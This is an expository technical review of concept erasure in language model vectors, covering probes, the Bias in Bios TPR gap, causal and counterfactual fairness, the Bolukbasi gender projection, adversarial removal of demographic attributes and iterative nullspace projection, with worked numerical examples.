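# Removing protected attributes from BERT representations, and whether this removes their causal effect

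## Background: vectors, probes and two senses of removing an attribute

Concept erasure techniques edit a language model's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or race, from them. Researchers use these techniques to keep protected attributes (personal characteristics on which a decision should not depend) out of automated decisions and to find out what a model relies on. "Removing" gender from a model can mean that nobody can predict gender from its vectors any more, or it can have the causal meaning that gender no longer affects the model's output. It is not obvious that achieving one achieves the other.

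### BERT and its vectors

Much of the experimental work uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked out 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to guess the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. The smaller of the two published versions, BERT-base, has 12 layers. At every layer, each word piece has a vector of 768 numbers, called its representation, which the next layer revises using the surrounding words.

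BERT places a special classification token, CLS, at the front of every input. This token doesn't represent any word, and its vector at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. A text classifier can take that vector's 768 numbers as its only input.

Fine-tuning BERT adds an output layer and adjusts all of the model's parameters on the new task. Using BERT frozen leaves its parameters unchanged and trains only a separate classifier on its vectors. Devlin and colleagues tested both on marking names in text, and their best frozen set-up came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning. They warned that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning, because pretraining used it only for the passage-order exercise. Even so, the frozen vector holds a good deal of information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it to predict which of 28 professions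 a person had, with 80.9% accuracy.

Frozen vectors suit research on erasure because only the edit changes the representation. The results may not carry over to a fine-tuned model, where further training can change what information the vectors contain. Researchers still use frozen vectors. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested a new method on frozen CLS vectors from BERT-base, as well as vectors from GPT-2 and two newer models, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

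### Probes and projections

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total is above or below zero. To choose among 28 professions, it uses a separate set of weights for each and picks the profession with the highest total.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to inspect a model. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model f turns a text x into a vector f_l(x) at layer l, and a second classifier g learns to predict some property z from that vector while f stays unchanged. If g predicts z well on new texts, the vector contains information about z. Researchers usually compare g's score with the score from always guessing the most common value of z. *Probing Classifiers* also reviews an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang trained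 probes on random labels, which the probes could fit only by memorising. The experiment showed that memorising could account for more of the accuracy of non-linear probes than of linear ones.

A small picture shows what a projection does. Suppose BERT's vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and that a woman's biography came out as (3, 1) and a man's as (2, 4). A gender probe with weights w = (1, −1) gives the woman's vector 3 − 1 = 2 and the man's 2 − 4 = −2, so it tells them apart by the sign. A projection deletes the part of each vector x that lies along w, and that part is

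(w·x / w·w) w

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. For the woman's vector this is (2/2)(1, −1) = (1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2). The man's vector becomes (3, 3). The probe now gives both of them zero.

A new probe can still recover gender after the projection. With weights (1, 1) and a constant of −5, it gives −1 for the woman and +1 for the man. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this often happens with real data too, because many directions can each carry part of an attribute. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. For the same reason, a proper test of erasure uses an attacker, which is a classifier that researchers train after the edit. The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

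### Bias in Bios and the TPR gap

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the standard test bed in *Bias in Bios*. They searched sixteen crawls of the web, made between 2014 and 2018, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This gave them 397,340 short English biographies in 28 professions, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, which gives only two values, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither. The main task is to predict the profession from the biography without its first sentence, which states the profession.

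Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" is an obvious remedy for gender bias here, but it leaves other clues to gender in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted these words and trained classifiers to predict gender from what was left. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in every profession, so random guessing would score 50%. A classifier working from the set of words present scored 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network scored 68.2%. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the strongest clues.

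Their measure of bias starts from the true positive rate, or TPR: the share of people in a profession whom the classifier correctly places in it. For gender g and profession y, with Y the true profession and Ŷ the predicted one,

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other gender, y)

For example, one of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, so the gap for women is −0.165. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. Out of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier would therefore find about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men. Women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it finds, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

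Later papers combine the gaps for all professions into one figure, the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. For example, gaps of −0.165 and +0.165 average to zero, but their root mean square is 0.165. Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.184 for frozen BERT vectors before any erasure.

The TPR gap compares different people. Female and male surgeons may have different specialities or describe the same work differently, and the gap may come from these differences. A gap is a reason to suspect that gender affects the prediction, but it does not measure the effect.

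### One biography, three claims

De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate their task with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. After its first sentence, her biography mentions a degree with honours from Lehigh University in 1998 and years of experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. Now delete "Nancy" and change "she" to "he". Someone who says that a profession classifier is free of gender could mean any of these things about it:

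- **Not readable.** No probe of a given kind can predict gender from the vectors. This is a claim about a whole collection of vectors, and Lee's biography alone could neither confirm nor refute it.
- **Not used.** Whatever the vectors contain, the profession classifier does not draw on gender when it answers.
- **No effect.** The classifier would have given the same answer had Nancy Lee been a man.

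A probe can recover an attribute from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use that attribute for its task. In the two-number picture, a profession classifier with weights (1, 1) gives the woman's original vector (3, 1) and her projected vector (2, 2) the same total, 4. The gender probe easily recovered gender from the original vector, but the profession classifier doesn't use the gender direction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in trained networks. They added a property to synthetic data as random noise, unrelated to the task, and a probe still recovered it from the model's vectors considerably above chance. Belinkov explains that the probe and the original model are trained separately, so the probe's success cannot show what the model does with the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)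 still lists this "probe causality problem" as an open weakness of probing.

The opposite inference, that a model does not use an attribute if probes cannot predict it, looks safer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague, but gives the necessary condition that the model's outputs must share information with the concept. If no classifier in some family can predict gender from the vectors, a model that takes those vectors as input cannot use gender either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are a fair test for a linear profession classifier applied to the CLS vector, but a much weaker test for a deep network that processes the vector further.

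To test whether predictions would change, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the pronoun swap on their whole test set, with first names removed. Predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies with the classifier based on word presence, 12.2% with the one based on averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. They note that this measures what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's markers. It doesn't measure what the classifier would predict if the *person* were of the other gender, because a male Nancy Lee might have written a different biography or had a different career.

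### Total and direct effects

A causal model makes the difference exact. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which every variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable is to strike out its equation and set the value by hand, as an experimenter would, while the other equations go on working. Pearl writes this as do(G = woman). The average causal effect of gender on a prediction Ŷ, say on whether the classifier answers "nurse", is then

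E[Ŷ | do(G = woman)] − E[Ŷ | do(G = man)]

where E stands for the average. Merely comparing women's biographies with men's would give a different quantity, since more of the women may be nurses to begin with. For biographies a simple causal graph looks like this, with arrows for causes and a dotted line for correlation:

```
gender ─────────► text ────► vector ────► prediction
   :               ▲
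   :               │
profession ────────┘
```

Gender and profession both shape the text. BERT computes the vector from the text alone, and the classifier computes the prediction from the vector alone. Swapping pronouns changes the text, and erasure changes the vector but not the text, so neither intervenes on gender itself. The dotted line also means that a direction in the vector that encodes gender may encode some information about profession, which makes it hard to erase one and keep the other.

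The *total effect* of gender includes every consequence of setting it. Suppose that "she" in place of "he" raises the probability of the answer "nurse" by 0.10, that a mention of patient support raises it by 0.20, and that being a woman raises the chance of such a mention from 30% to 60%. The total effect is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.16. The *direct effect*, with everything else the text says held fixed, is 0.10. The term "direct" is loose, because even the pronoun reaches the classifier through the text. If gender also influences which career a person enters, the total effect includes that influence, and part of the effect will consist of correct answers about people who do have different jobs. An analyst who wants to exclude this part must hold profession fixed and report having done so.

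Courts have tended to ask about direct effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) quotes a 1996 American court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race or sex been different and all else the same. Pearl shows that "all else the same" has two readings. The controlled direct effect holds the other variables at a level the analyst chooses, while the natural direct effect holds them at the level they would have had anyway. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the untreated patient would take no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin held at one tablet is not zero. The two readings agree when effects are simple and additive, as in the nurse example, but may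 differ in a neural network.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned the causal question into a criterion for individuals. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other observed facts about a person, and U the background factors that the model does not observe and that A does not cause. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A could take,

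P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means "with A set to a′". To apply the criterion to Nancy Lee, one would infer from her biography the traits that gender did not cause, set gender to male, use the equations to generate the biography a man with those traits would have had, and run the classifier on it. Everything that gender affects may change, so the criterion concerns the total effect of gender, and a classifier can pass the pronoun swap but fail the criterion. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some causal paths and forbid others.

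Their best-known example shows that leaving out the protected attribute can itself introduce unfairness. In the example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer who prices by colour alone overcharges that group. A linear model that uses both colour and race gives counterfactually fair prices, because the race term cancels the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving. Using only variables that the protected attribute does not influence also guarantees counterfactual fairness, but this is little help with biographies, where gender influences the text and the whole vector comes from the text.

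The criterion is stricter than a zero average effect, which would allow a classifier to favour half of the women and penalise the other half. It is also harder to check. Kusner and colleagues admit that the equations behind a counterfactual are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. Demographic parity, by contrast, is a purely statistical condition, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal apparatus adds little, because any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence.

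## 2016 to 2019: a fixed gender direction and training against an adversary

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings with a single projection. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, whereas BERT computes a new vector each time a word occurs. They used 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings trained on Google News articles. In these embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

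### Deleting a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other senses (one can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation). The researchers therefore computed the first principal component of the differences, which is the single direction that accounts for most of their variation. They called this direction g and scaled it to length 1.

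Next they separated words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". They drew up a list of 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a linear classifier extended it to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary of 3 million. Every other word counted as neutral. The *neutralise* step projects g out of each neutral word's vector w and rescales the rest to length 1:

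w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The *equalise* step takes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" and makes their vectors identical except for their gender components, which it makes equal in size and opposite in sign. For example, if vectors had two numbers, the first of them gender, "grandmother" might be (0.28, 0.96), "grandfather" (−0.6, 0.8) and "babysit", after neutralising, (0, 1). The similarity of "babysit" to each word, measured by the dot product, would be 0.96 for "grandmother" and 0.8 for "grandfather". Equalising changes the second number in both words to their average, 0.88, and the first to 0.475 for "grandmother" and −0.475 for "grandfather", which keeps each vector's length at 1. "Babysit" then has a similarity of 0.88 to both.

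To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the vectors to generate 150 word pairs analogous to she/he, and asked ten crowd workers about each. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before the edit and in 6% after it. The analogy "he is to doctor as she is to ..." produced "nurse" with the original vectors and "physician" with the edited ones. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by at most 0.4 points, so the edit did little other harm that these tests could detect.

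### What the deletion left behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link gender-neutral words. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After the edit, "receptionist" ranked lower among the words associated with "softball", but they had no ground truth for measuring this indirect bias in general.

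Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remained in word vectors after an edit that removed the gender direction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, measured by their position on the original he–she direction, and excluded words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm sorted the thousand vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before the edit and 92.5% after it. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the direction of their bias with 98.25% accuracy before the edit and 88.88% after it.

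They found the same weakness in a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018), which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one coordinate that users can drop. For this method, the clusters still matched with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier reached 96.53%.

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose three numbers represent each word, and the first is its position along the he–she direction. Let "nurse" be (2, 3, 1), "receptionist" (2, 3, 0) and "captain" (−2, −3, 1). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 3, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (0, −3, 1). "Nurse" is now no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", and a classifier can use the second number alone to identify which words used to lean female. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They argue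 that the remaining associations matter more in practice, because a CV classifier could learn to penalise one stereotypically female word and extend the penalty to its neighbours, even if "she" never appears in its input.

The tests used only the most strongly biased words, so the accuracies don't describe the whole vocabulary, but they do show that gender was still readable after the projection.

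### Training against an adversary

A different approach leaves the choice of directions to training. The technique comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, who wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture to work on another, and therefore wanted vectors that did not reveal which kind a picture was. To hide a protected attribute, researchers put the attribute in place of the kind of picture. The network has three parts:

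```
                       ┌──► task classifier c ──► main task y
text x ──► encoder h ──┤
                       └──► reversal layer ──► adversary ──► attribute z
```

The encoder turns a text x into a vector h(x). The task classifier c predicts the main task label y from that vector, and the adversary tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same vector. Each prediction has a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training pursues two goals together:

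- The adversary's weights change to minimise L(adv(h(x)), z).
- The encoder's and task classifier's weights change to minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

The adversary's loss appears in both training objectives, but with a minus sign in the encoder's. The adversary learns to predict an attribute such as gender, while the encoder learns to make those predictions worse without hurting the main task too much.

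Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which tells how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. Ganin and Lempitsky found that they could get both goals out of ordinary gradient descent by placing a *gradient-reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. When the network makes predictions, this layer passes the vector on unchanged. When gradients flow back through it, it multiplies them by −λ. With step size μ, an encoder weight θ therefore changes by the rule

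θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

The coefficient λ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to doing the task. Suppose that increasing one encoder weight would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training increases the weight, which hides the attribute better but makes the model slightly worse at the task. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so training decreases the weight. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because an adversary's gradients are mostly noise early in training.

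### A fresh attacker

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training removes the information it appears to remove. Their encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector, a list of 300 numbers, was the text's representation. The task classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each.

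Elazar and Goldberg could find no suitable public data on hiring or credit, so they used tweets and two harmless main tasks. The classifier had to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, since deleted by the researchers, in the sentiment task, and whether it had addressed another user in the mention task. The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, whose makers had inferred them from each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors, which makes race unusually easy to infer from the text. The labels for gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over) came from a dataset of 436 Twitter users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Each training set had 160,000 tweets or slightly more, with 10,000 held back for evaluation.

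In the balanced data, each value of the attribute was equally common within each class of the main task, so guessing would score 50%. In the unbalanced data, the attribute was correlated with the task label. For example, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones might come from men. The attacker always trained on balanced data, since it could otherwise have predicted gender well from sentiment alone.

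After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, and trained and was evaluated on the same tweets. Its accuracies were as follows:

| Main task | Attribute | No adversary, unbalanced | No adversary, balanced | With adversary, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 73.5% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
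| Mention | Race | 73.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 64.0% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.7% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The encoder picked up race, gender and age even from balanced data, where they did not help with the task. Adversarial training reduced the leak by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only 1.6 points for gender. The adversary's own accuracy stayed near 50% during training, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the attribute was gone. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the attacker did even better at recovering race in the sentiment task, with 59.7% accuracy.

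They then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways:

- **Larger adversaries.** They raised the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This reduced the leak of gender to 55.4%, but no larger adversary improved on the original for race. With 5,000 units, age leaked more than it had without any adversary.
- **Heavier weights.** Raising λ to 1.5 brought gender down to 54.9%. For race it made things worse, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance.
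- **Ensembles.** They trained several adversaries at once, each from a different random start, in the hope that each would find a different trace of the attribute. Five adversaries gave the best results for race (54.8%) and gender (54.1%). With ten, the main task could not be learned at all.

Combining these measures brought no further gain. On the unbalanced sentiment data, the attacker recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after training with one adversary and 58.6% after training with five. Using five adversaries also lowered main-task performance by 8 points compared with using none.

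### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The attacker was no more powerful than the adversary, so greater power does not explain its success. Overfitting alone does not explain it either, because the encoder had not removed all the protected information even from its training tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, the attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

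A more likely explanation is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose the encoder gives women +1 and men −1 on some coordinate, and the adversary predicts "woman" whenever the number is positive. If the encoder then shifts everyone up by 2, women have 3 and men have 1. The adversary now predicts "woman" every time and scores 50%, but a new classifier with its threshold at 2 would still separate the groups perfectly. The adversary would find that threshold too if the encoder stopped changing. An attacker can find it because it trains on frozen vectors.

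Four years earlier, Ganin and Lempitsky had written that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups of vectors, provided that the adversary has been trained optimally. If it hasn't, a low score may reflect a poor adversary rather than a small difference between the groups.

Rare words may also play a part. Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in tweets where the attackers consistently identified the author's race correctly than in tweets where the attackers disagreed. They suggest that the adversary had too few chances to correct the vectors of such words. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a linear classifier still recovered attributes after adversarial training, and that this is more likely when the adversary has limited capacity or the attribute correlates with the main task. Later theoretical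 work has examined such correlations in detail.

### What the attacker had picked up

An attacker's score can also mislead in the other direction. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, distinguishes three kinds of pattern that an attacker might use. Some patterns hold in almost any text, such as the phrase "as a mother". Some hold only in one kind of text. Others are accidents of a particular sample and have nothing to do with the attribute.

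They repeated the experiments on gender and age, but not those on race. After adversarial training, the attacker recovered gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on tweets by authors who were not in the training data, still significantly better than chance. They then applied the same attacker to texts from other sources. Its accuracy for gender was 52.6% on a new collection of tweets by 100 authors, and between 48.3% and 50.0% on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Its accuracy for age was also close to 50%, except on blogs, where it reached 55.1%.

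Attackers did no better on the new texts when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. One such attacker scored 50.9% for gender on the 100 authors. Barrett and colleagues infer that the leaks of gender and age were mostly peculiar to the original sample and would not have biased the model's decisions about new people. They also showed 28 volunteers tweets for which the attackers had confidently identified the author's gender. The volunteers could not reliably tell which tweets were by men and which were by women.

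This is good evidence that an attacker can score above chance without the model's decisions being biased. It is weaker evidence that the vectors of the new texts contained no gender, because an attacker trained on those texts might have found other patterns in them. It also does not overturn the result for race, which the attacker had recovered from unseen tweets, though these came from the same corpus. Barrett and colleagues say that their findings do not settle whether adversarial training is a good way to remove bias, and they recommend testing attackers on new samples and other kinds of text.

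### Adversaries since 2019

Training against an adversary is also delicate. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) applied it to word embeddings, among other things, and called it "hard to get right and often touchy" because the wrong settings quickly made the algorithm diverge. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) improved on the ensembles by pushing the adversaries to rely on different features, and reported less bias and steadier training. Others have fine-tuned BERT itself against an adversary as a baseline for newer projection methods.

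Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes and trained it against an adversary that predicted the patient's recorded race from the vector of the prompt's last word piece. With five equally common groups, chance was 20%. A new linear classifier predicted race from that vector with 20.3% accuracy, compared with 23.0% after fine-tuning without the adversary, so there had been little to remove. Accuracy was still about 32% on the average of all the prompt's vectors, which the adversary had not targeted. Information about race also still reached the output by other routes. A classifier that read the summaries predicted race with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for summaries from the model without fine-tuning.

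Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared an adversary with the simpler remedy of deleting names, pronouns and titles. They trained networks to score 24,000 synthetic CVs, using deliberately biased scores as the target, and checked how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased scores each network placed in its own top 100. With frozen BERT vectors, the results were:

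| Treatment | Top men found | Top women found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 39.2% |
| Adversary | 93.9% | 49.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 81.6% | 66.7% |
| Both | 91.8% | 68.6% |

The adversary helped far more with some other models. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, it raised the share of top women found from 35.3% to 68.6%. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend using an adversary in addition to deleting gendered words.

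Ravfogel and colleagues point out that training against an adversary also requires a main task, which makes it a poor fit for ready-made word embeddings. They went back to projection, but their experiments indicated that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions rather than just one.

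## 2020: iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions to delete by training classifiers instead of comparing chosen pairs of words. Ravfogel and colleagues start with vectors labeled with an attribute, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. They look for a matrix P that turns each vector x into an edited vector Px, achieving linear guardedness while harming other uses of the vectors as little as possible. Unlike adversarial training, INLP doesn't change the model that produced the vectors.

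### The algorithm

P starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the edited vectors.
2. Find the nullspace of the classifier's weights, which is the set of all vectors for which the weights give a total of zero.
3. Add to P a projection onto that nullspace, and edit the vectors again with the new P.

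The rounds continue until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance, from 35 to 300.

For an attribute with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector w. If w has length 1, the result of the projection simplifies to

x − (w·x)w

If the classifier's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8) and the representation is x = (2, 1), the classifier's total is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose total is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every projected vector has a total of 0, so this classifier gives the same answer for everyone.

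The projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one round changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their totals:

|distance before − distance after| ≤ |w·x − w·x′|

For example, (1.2, 1.6) also has a total of 2, and it is 1 away from (2, 1). The projection moves these points to (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), which are still 1 apart. Two words that lean equally towards "he" therefore stay as far apart as they were. This bound covers a single round, and the losses can add up over many rounds. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shortens the vectors, which eventually shrink to zero.

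### Why one round is not enough

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that separate two groups with the widest possible margin. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that when a boundary can separate the groups, its direction depends only on the vectors closest to it. Deleting that direction ensures that no linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly, but the other vectors may still differ enough for a new classifier to classify most of them correctly.

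*Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post by Ravfogel and Elazar, reports results for word embeddings. After they removed the differences between the vectors for he–she, John–Mary and father–mother, a classifier still identified gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing only the first direction that INLP found reduced the accuracy to 86%, and removing 35 directions reduced it to chance.

The number of rounds needed to remove an attribute depends on the attribute and the model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies INLP to reward models, which score language models' answers and may favour long ones. In one small reward model, a classifier's score for detecting length fell from 1.000 to 0.770 after one round, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One direction therefore held only part of the information about length.

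### How the projections combine

A second projection could in principle undo the first. For example, if the second round deleted the direction (1, 0) from the vector (0.8, −0.6), the result would be (0, −0.6), and the first classifier's total would be −0.48 instead of zero.

INLP avoids this because each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The proof assumes that training starts from zero weights and uses gradient descent on a convex loss, which is a loss with no false minimum to get stuck in. Each step then adds some multiple of a training vector to the weights. In the second round, every training vector has already lost its component along w₁. A sum of such vectors can't have a component along w₁ either, so w₁·w₂ = 0. When the two projections are multiplied together, the cross term disappears:

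(I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and wwᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along w. The two projections can be applied in either order, and their product is itself a projection because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Both classifiers now give zero for every vector, and the same argument extends to any number of rounds. But multiplying hundreds of matrices accumulates rounding errors, so in practice Ravfogel and colleagues collect all the deleted directions and compute a single projection from them.

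With a two-valued attribute, each round removes one dimension. In the two-number example, the first round leaves a line and a second would leave only the point zero. In BERT, 300 rounds can remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of this loss is unnecessary in the related case of linear regression, and the same may be true here.

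The deleted part of each vector, x − Px, can also be useful. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) used INLP to find the directions in which a language model encodes a persona, such as an assistant that uses emojis. They then scaled that part of the vectors up or down while the model wrote its answer. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, this significantly weakened five of the six personas they tested. Other researchers use INLP for amnesic probing, which deletes a property and measures how much worse the model then performs.

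### Word embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. They then ran 35 rounds of INLP, using an SVM that sorted words into these three classes. Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, a new linear classifier scored 49.3%, which is no better than chance.

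A linear classifier scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% when Ravfogel and colleagues instead deleted ten hand-picked directions, one for each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. INLP's improvement over earlier projections therefore did not come only from deleting more directions.

A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the fully edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Yet a non-linear SVM, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used to show the weakness of earlier methods, did no better than chance. One non-linear classifier's failure to recover gender is therefore poor evidence that others will fail.

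Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated other tests from Gonen and Goldberg:

- **Clusters.** For the 4,000 most biased words, the overlap between the clusters and the words' original leanings fell from 100% to 0.31%.
- **Associations with names.** In the original vectors, men's and women's names differed in how close they were to words for career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art. All three differences remained statistically significant after the edit by Bolukbasi and colleagues, but none did after INLP.
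- **Neighbours.** For each profession, they measured what share of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender, and compared this with the profession's own original leaning. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

On the neighbour test, Gonen and Goldberg had reported a fall from 0.747 to 0.606 after Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit. Gonen and Goldberg used different embeddings, so the comparison is rough, but INLP has no clear advantage on this measure. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may stay close to other scientific words that originally leaned male only because they concern the same subject. The measure can't distinguish this similarity in subject from remaining gender bias.

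As a side effect, INLP brought the similarity of word vectors closer to people's ratings of how similar the words are in meaning. On the standard SimLex-999 test, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489, although the edit had removed information. "Null It Out" offers no firm explanation, but suggests that the original vectors contained a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity.

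Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment and found a different explanation for the rise in similarity scores. Having fewer dimensions was enough to produce most of it. The linear classifier had already come close to chance after 12 rounds with three classes, or 14 with two, and most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14. When they deleted 35 random directions instead, the correlation still rose to 0.447 on average. With one projection to remove gender and 34 random ones, it reached 0.478.

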